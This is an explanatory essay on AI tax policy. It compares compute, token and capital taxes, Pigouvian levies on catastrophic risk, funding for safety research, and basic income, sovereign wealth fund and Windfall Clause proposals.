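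Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, are more favourable to taxing compute. They reason that software is easy to copy and hardware is not, so once AI can do every essential task, the owners of scarce chips and robots will receive almost all income. A token tax might reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, but it would become irrelevant as the share of income going to AI software shrank. A tax on capital, including compute, would keep reducing inequality. They rank policies by their effect on inequality and deliberately leave out saving decisions, so their framework cannot measure the damage to investment that concerns Korinek and Lockwood.

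### Steering technology and pricing danger

Korinek and Lockwood analyse taxes only as a way to raise money. They set aside taxing AI to change the kind of technology that companies develop or to make companies pay for harm they cause to others.

*Steering Technological Progress*, a 2025 paper by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argues for steering technology because companies choosing what to invent ignore the effect on other people's wages. If redistributing income afterwards is costly, the government can do better by discouraging inventions that replace workers and encouraging those that make workers more productive. A tax on robots does some of this, because it makes a better robot less profitable to develop than a better tool for a human worker. Korinek and Lockwood write that similar reasoning applies to compute and token taxes. However, a uniform compute tax would fall on both kinds of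 invention. Korinek and Stiglitz also found that steering stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters for the damage they cause. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies his idea to AI and includes catastrophic risk among the possible harms. Suppose a training run would earn its developer $500 million but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would be better off without the run. The developer will go ahead anyway, because it could never pay $10 trillion and has little reason to count losses beyond its own worth. A tax of $1 billion would stop the run by making it unprofitable.

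This argument holds despite the objection to taxing inputs, because a company's cheapest method may not be the cheapest for society if other people bear some of the cost. Korinek and Lockwood themselves say that taxing such harms to others can make an economy more efficient.

The right rate is hard to set because nobody can estimate the chance of disaster with any confidence. In the example, the right tax would be $10 million if that chance were 1 in a million, and $10 billion if it were 1 in 1,000. Faivre and Cen also warn that a company may treat a corrective tax as a fee and carry on. A rule that forbids the most dangerous training until the developer meets safety conditions may suit catastrophic risks better than a tax. A tax has one practical advantage in the United States, where the Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation.

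Compute is also a poor measure of danger. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of training computation to identify models that need closer scrutiny, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked. Such a threshold only has to pick out models worth examining, whereas a tax applies to every unit of computation, dangerous or not. The tax might be higher on a large weather model than on a small model that can help design pathogens. If developers learned to train an equally capable model with half the computation, the tax would halve but the danger would stay the same. And a developer that spends heavily on safeguards would pay as much as one that spends nothing, unless the law gave a credit for meeting safety standards, an option that Faivre and Cen mention.

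### Would a tax slow innovation?

Opponents of a compute tax say it would hold back the technology most likely to raise incomes. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, cites an official forecast that US productivity will grow by 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with more than 3% in many years of the 1960s. ITIF expects AI to help close that gap and argues that a tax would deter small firms most. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that AI leads its users to further inventions and that a tax would make all of them more expensive. Reason is more open to taxing AI services when consumers buy them, much as Korinek and Lockwood propose.

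Albrecht asks, as Summers did about robots, whether governments should subsidise compute instead of taxing it, since what one company learns may lower costs for everyone. But he distrusts this kind of argument, which people can invent for anything they like, and does not recommend a subsidy. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) supports a subsidy for a different reason. In its model, AI raises manual workers' wages relative to those of cognitive workers, so subsidising AI makes redistribution easier. The robot-tax studies suggested a similar argument for subsidising AI that replaces well-paid workers.

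None of these critics estimates how much a tax would reduce investment in compute, and there seems to be no good estimate elsewhere. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, lists companies' sensitivity to AI prices as an open research question. Estimates for other equipment vary too widely to help, as Zwick's dispute with Acemoglu and colleagues showed.

The tax would also be added to a system that already favours AI investment. Ramzanali lists state sales-tax exemptions and local property-tax reductions for data centres on top of the federal deductions, and cites effective federal tax rates of 1.4% for Amazon and 7.9% for Alphabet, against an official rate of 21%. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* says that US tax law also subsidises companies that borrow to build AI data centres. Removing these advantages would slow construction too, but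 would be hard to call a penalty on innovation. The International Monetary Fund staff paper *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024) advised against special taxes on AI, which it said would hurt productivity and be hard to administer. But it suggested that governments reconsider tax incentives that encourage companies to replace workers, and tax capital income in general more effectively.

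Cato Institute (2026) argues that workers would end up paying for a tax on AI capital, because it would reduce investment and therefore productivity and wages. This is plausible where AI makes workers more productive. But where AI can do the whole job, no employer will pay a person much more than the AI costs, so a tax that raises the price of AI also raises the wage that person can ask for.

### Slowing AI and raising money

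Some supporters want the tax to slow AI, and others want it to raise revenue. Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, point out that these aims conflict. Suppose businesses spend $100 billion a year on compute. A 10% tax that reduced this spending by 5% would raise $9.5 billion. A 100% tax that reduced it by 90% would raise only $10 billion and would cripple the industry. Low revenue would be acceptable if the purpose were to prevent a catastrophe, but the government could not rely on the money to pay for anything else.

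The tax base, which Albrecht and Cato both think is too small to matter, may be larger than they suggest. According to Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), the data-centre boom could require investment worth 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032. A 10% tax on all of it would raise 0.36% of GDP a year if investment didn't fall. That would be a large sum for a single programme, but only about 1.4% of what American governments collect in total. Korinek, whom Albrecht quotes, also says a compute tax "would not really make a significant impact."

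ITIF doubts that governments need to replace lost revenue. It calculates that labour's share of income, now about 57%, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before total tax revenue declined, whereas it has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. This suggests that a sudden collapse in revenue is unlikely, but it does not rule out the slower problem that Korinek and Lockwood describe, in which revenue keeps rising in dollars but shrinks relative to the economy and to what people need from the government.

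### Would AI training move abroad?

A trained model's weights are a file, so a company can train a model in Canada and sell it in Ohio. A US tax on training would apply only to training done in the United States, and Albrecht expects developers to respond by moving to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever electricity is cheap. ITIF reports that AI companies are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico because of opposition to data centres at home.

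Moving compute abroad still costs money, because owners cannot relocate a data centre they have already built, and a new one needs land, chips and a large supply of power. On a training run that costs $1 billion, a 3% tax comes to $30 million, which a developer might pay to avoid a year's delay. A 30% tax would come to $300 million, a much stronger reason to move. Bunn and Muresiano (2026) oppose special AI taxes in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, but note that Loudoun County in Virginia was able to lower residents' taxes in 2025 partly because data centre owners there pay so much property tax. This shows that companies will pay tax to be in a particular place, but not how they would react to an additional national tax.

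ITIF claims that a US tax would only redirect investment abroad, not slow AI worldwide. This is probably too strong, since building elsewhere takes time and money, but nobody has measured the delay. Relocation matters most for a tax meant to reduce catastrophic risk, because a dangerous model trained abroad can still harm Americans and the US government would have less power to inspect it. Such a tax needs agreement among the countries where developers could train their models.

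*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models how European countries might tax AI, distinguishes between the income from servers and the rent that a developer earns on the AI model itself. A country that imports AI can tax the servers' income if the servers are on its territory, but the developer can book the rent in a low-tax country regardless of where the servers are.

A token tax on buyers avoids both problems. If a customer in Greece pays for AI, Greece collects the tax, even if the company trained the model in Texas and runs it in Dubai. The company could avoid the tax only by giving up its Greek customers, since moving its computers would make no difference.

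### Collecting a token tax

Irwin and colleagues propose such a tax, added to the bill for tokens as a percentage. Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would exempt businesses, and they would also exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold. The cloud company that runs the model would check the developer's figures and report the tax to the government.

The checking has three steps:

- The cloud company tries to verify the number of tokens from its own records, without seeing inside the model.
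- If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway's oil taxes use official prices in a similar way, so that companies cannot understate what they earned.
- As a last resort, auditors inspect the model and the process that generates its output.

Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to do the first two steps reliably, so a tax introduced today would need the third. Companies would resist that step because it exposes their trade secrets. A developer can change how it splits text into tokens or bill for an expensive model while running a cheap one, and many models generate long chains of reasoning that the customer never sees.

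The proposed tax is a percentage of the bill, so much of this matters less than it seems. A tax office can check a company's declared sales against its invoices and bank records, as it does for any other sales tax.

The larger gap is use that nobody is billed for, as when people run open-weight models themselves or a developer uses its own models in-house. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, or hardware that reports how its owner uses it, but both would be intrusive and are still research ideas. If the law exempts businesses anyway, this unbilled use loses the government no revenue. It is a serious problem for a tax like Casar's, which is meant to reach employers who replace staff. A high rate would encourage those employers to run their own models, which large companies could do more easily than small ones.

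Foreign sellers are harder to tax than domestic ones. The EU already requires foreign companies to charge VAT on digital services they sell to its consumers, so a token tax could use the same system. A small developer with no European office might still ignore the tax, and if it covered businesses, a multinational could buy AI through a subsidiary in an untaxed country.

Governments may also face retaliation. When European countries introduced taxes on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together, such as the EU, could withstand that pressure better than one country alone. The United States could tax its own consumers' use of AI with much less risk of a trade dispute, since most of the leading sellers are American.

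## Spending the money on safety research, public goods or income

A small tax on AI could pay for a large research programme but not for a basic income. If AI companies sold $100 billion of services a year in the United States, a 3% levy like the one Amodei suggested would raise $3 billion, or about $12 for each of some 260 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost about $3.1 trillion a year. A 3% levy would cover that only if annual AI sales reached about $104 trillion, more than three times the output of the US economy.

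Safety research is much cheaper. Nobody keeps an official count, but governments and charities probably spent a few hundred million dollars on it in 2025, excluding AI companies' own work. A $3 billion programme would be several times larger and might at first need more trained researchers than are available.

### Paying for safety research

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. Under their proposal, a company with a $30 billion AI research budget would have to spend at least $10 billion of it this way, over three times what the 3% levy in the example above would raise from the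 whole industry.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The team responsible broke up in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute, and people familiar with its work told journalists that it never received anything close to 20%. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have covered a shrinking share of the company's compute, because it excluded anything bought after mid-2023.

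A government could make such a share compulsory. The researchers would then work inside the companies, where they can study unreleased models. But the companies would have a strong incentive to relabel ordinary product work as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

A tax could pay for independent researchers, who are freer than a developer's own staff to publish findings that embarrass the company, although they would still need access to its models. Ordinary public funding could support the same researchers without waiting for AI companies to make sales, but Congress could cut it in any year's budget.

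In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan compares two ways an AI developer can free up compute for safety research, by serving customers less or by slowing its work on more capable models. In Gan's model, the developer starts with 45% of its compute serving customers, 50% in capabilities research and 5% in safety research. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the developer carries on at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51%, while customers lose the equivalent in value of about two months of normal service. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the results illustrate a trade-off and do not forecast the benefit of a real programme.

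In the model, taking compute from customers costs less than slowing capability research if customers can use most of the compute that becomes free once that research ends. Otherwise, slowing the research costs less. Gan also finds that slowing it costs less when it uses more than about 64% of a developer's compute, and cites one developer's accounts in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This matters for the choice of tax because a token tax would take money mainly from customers, while a tax on training would fall on capability research.

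Gan reports that Charles Jones, another economist, ended a 2025 paper on spending to reduce AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, should fund safety research. The best-known bills in Congress have other purposes. Casar's and Kelly's would spend the money on workers and the unemployed, and Sanders's would fund cash payments and services such as health care.

### Public goods and earmarking

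Safety research is partly a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay. Once someone publishes a better way to test models for dangerous abilities, every developer can use it, so each has a reason to let the others pay for the research. Advocates of AI taxes would also spend the revenue on schools, infrastructure and care for the elderly. These bring wider benefits, but not all of them are public goods in this strict sense.

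Earmarking can make a new tax easier to accept, because voters see what they are getting for it. It also partly protects a programme from yearly budget disputes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite the Highway Trust Fund and the Medicare trust funds as American examples in *Sharing the Algorithm*.

The Highway Trust Fund also illustrates the main weakness of earmarking, which is that revenue may not match need. The fund depends largely on a federal petrol tax that Congress has held at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, while construction costs have risen and cars have become more efficient. Since 2008 Congress has repeatedly topped up the fund from general revenue. An AI tax could just as easily raise too much as too little, because AI sales aren't tied to the number of useful safety projects or displaced workers.

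The money may also come too late. In Gan's model, safety research does the most good early, because its findings reduce every later risk, but a tax on AI sales raises the least money then. Congress could lend a programme money against future receipts, as Kelly's bill would. But even with an earmark, Congress could cut existing research grants as the new money came in, leaving total spending unchanged.

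### Yang's and Altman's dividends

Andrew Yang brought basic income into national politics when he ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. His Freedom Dividend would have paid every adult citizen $1,000 a month. He planned to fund it mainly with a 10% value-added tax, which he expected to raise about $800 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what the payments would cost today. He also counted on economic growth, other new taxes and savings on welfare. The welfare savings would have come from making people choose between the dividend and some existing benefits.

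In 2020 Yang also started the Data Dividend Project, which tried to organise people to demand payment from technology companies for using their data. People would receive money for the data they had supplied, whether or not they had lost any work. More recently, in *Tax the Bots*, Yang took up Amodei's idea of a 3% levy and said it could help pay for a basic income.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a much larger tax in the 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, an American Equity Fund would collect 2.5% of the market value of large companies, payable in shares, and 2.5% of the value of privately owned land, payable in cash. It would distribute both to all adults. Altman valued US companies at about $50 trillion and land at about $30 trillion, and expected the companies' value to double within ten years. By then, if land prices stayed flat, the two taxes would yield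 $3.25 trillion a year, or $13,000 for each of 250 million adults. Altman projected about $13,500.

Most of that would arrive as shares, which people would have to sell before they could spend the money. The tax would also apply to every large company, whether or not it used AI, and would reduce normal returns as well as economic rents. An investor expecting an 8% annual return would lose 2.5 percentage points of it. Issuing new shares to the fund every year would halve an original owner's stake in about 27 years.

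In 2024 Altman suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would receive a slice of a future model's computing power to use, sell or give away. People who needed money would sell their slice, so for them it would be a cash payment of uncertain value, which would fall if compute became cheaper.

Altman had also helped fund a basic income trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. By 2025 Altman was less enthusiastic about cash alone, and said people would also want a share in what AI creates and a say in where it leads.

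### The AI companies' plans

Ownership is central to OpenAI's proposals of April 2026. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels quotes the company's plan for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI and could pay them the returns. The fund would invest in both AI companies and businesses that use AI. This is safer than owning AI developers alone, because competition may force developers to cut their prices until most of the profit goes to the businesses that use AI.

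OpenAI said only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to finance the fund. According to Angelo (2026), the company also suggested moving taxes from labour to capital, including higher taxes on corporate income. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory."

Anthropic's plan, published in June 2026, depends on how many people are out of work. Anthropic (2026) sets out three levels:

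| Unemployment | Main measures | Possible contribution from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for more people, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain workers | Shares for the investment accounts |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments to people who have exhausted it, rules or incentives to slow job losses | No new tax named |
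| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possibly a basic income or a sovereign wealth fund | Possible taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

At the highest level, Anthropic lists tokens, compute and revenue as possible bases for a levy on AI use, but says it is not ready to advocate any specific policy. It gives no tax rates and does not say what unemployment rate would count as "exceeding historical peaks". US unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 and 14.8% in April 2020. It was 4.2% in June 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the labour market yet.

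Anthropic would therefore consider an AI levy only in conditions far worse than today's, whereas Casar's tax would apply from the start. Waiting avoids taxing a useful technology for harm it may never cause. But the unemployment rate may not reflect all of that harm, for example if programmers keep their jobs but earn less. Anthropic accepts this and wants governments to track wages and labour's share of income too. A government that waited for record unemployment would also need to design its new taxes in advance.

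In a personal essay published alongside the plan, Amodei supported "mechanisms such as universal basic income" if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*). He would fund them by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax.

### Taking shares instead of cash

Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. Companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI or advanced robotics would pay a tax by issuing enough new shares to a public fund to give it half the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, so an investor who owned 10% would be left with 5%. Companies with other lines of business would first have to split off their AI operations.

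*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) values the fund at $7 trillion. The fund could pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is slightly more than $1,000 per person. That is over a hundred times the yield of the 3% levy, but still only about $85 per person a month. The $7 trillion estimate relies on current share prices, which would probably fall if investors expected government directors to put other goals ahead of profit.

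It is unclear where the cash for payouts would come from. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares, and Avi-Yonah points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies do not typically pay dividends. The fund could use its votes to demand dividends, which would leave the companies with less to invest. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest borrowing against the shares, but the interest would reduce later payouts.

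Sanders calls the levy a one-time tax, and a levy on existing shares cannot discourage investments already made. But whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company needs $10 billion and will be worth $100 billion after raising it. The new investors would get 10% of the company for their $10 billion, and the fund would get another 10% without paying. The existing owners would give up twice as much of the company as they would now to raise the same amount. The founders of a new AI company would also know that they would lose half of it once its receipts passed $200 million.

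Avi-Yonah traces the bill to the work of law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who proposed a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in shares. They left the rate open but did not want the government to have a controlling stake. They argue that the public deserves a share because companies trained their models on people's writing, art and conversations, often without permission. They cite the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, which gave a 23% stake to people who had sued it over the use of their data. But that settlement was with a group of claimants and does not establish that everyone has a claim on every AI company.

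Opponents see the levy as expropriation. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute contrasts it with the wealth funds of Norway and Alaska, which invest income from natural resources those governments already owned or controlled. The training material gives the public some moral claim to the companies' value, but that value also comes from chips, engineering and investors' money, so it is hard to see how anyone could arrive at a public share of exactly half.

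A court might also find that the levy is a taking of private property, for which the Constitution requires fair compensation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones but doesn't confiscate them. They also note that in 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax payable in oyster shells, but concede that courts have not settled whether shares are interchangeable enough to count as a tax payment.

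The bill would give the government a great deal of control over companies. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose directors. Those directors would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at shareholders' expense. The commission could therefore press a company to delay a dangerous model.

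DeHaven doubts that a government could stay neutral towards companies it partly owned while also regulating, buying from and investigating them. If a safety rule cut AI share prices by 20%, it would also cut a $1,000 dividend by about $200, giving voters a reason to oppose the rule. Avi-Yonah warns that voters would also blame the government for any harm the companies did. He favours a "golden share", which gives a government special control rights without requiring it to own half the company.

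American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that companies could use a government director to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. It also objects to one owner holding half of each of the major competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating these companies, but this would be hard to enforce when all its directors have the same goals.

Public ownership still has some support in both parties, although Sanders's bill had no co-sponsors in June. President Trump has proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies, and Fortune (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours using the shares to fund Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

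### The Windfall Clause

AI companies could also commit in advance to donating a large part of any profits so high that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them, as *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, including people outside the country where the company pays tax. The main advantage of asking early is that a company nowhere near such profits gives up little by committing.

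Under an illustrative scale, a company would donate nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's annual output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is about $120 trillion, so donations would begin once profits passed $120 billion. A company with profits of $200 billion would give $800 million, while one with profits of $3 trillion would give about $371 billion. The clause would therefore provide almost nothing for safety research or displaced workers before AI had transformed the economy.

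A signed contract would be easier to enforce than a public statement if someone outside the company had the right to sue. But the company might still move profits to an affiliate that had not signed, or persuade the other parties to renegotiate. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, under which its first outside investors could earn at most 100 times their money and anything beyond that went to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, though the nonprofit kept a large stake.

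No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way for sharing AI profits where taxes may fall short, but a company can decline to sign and keep all its profits. If its competitors sign, it can also raise money more easily than they can, because it can offer investors a larger share of any future windfall. A tax wouldn't create this advantage, because it applies to all of them.
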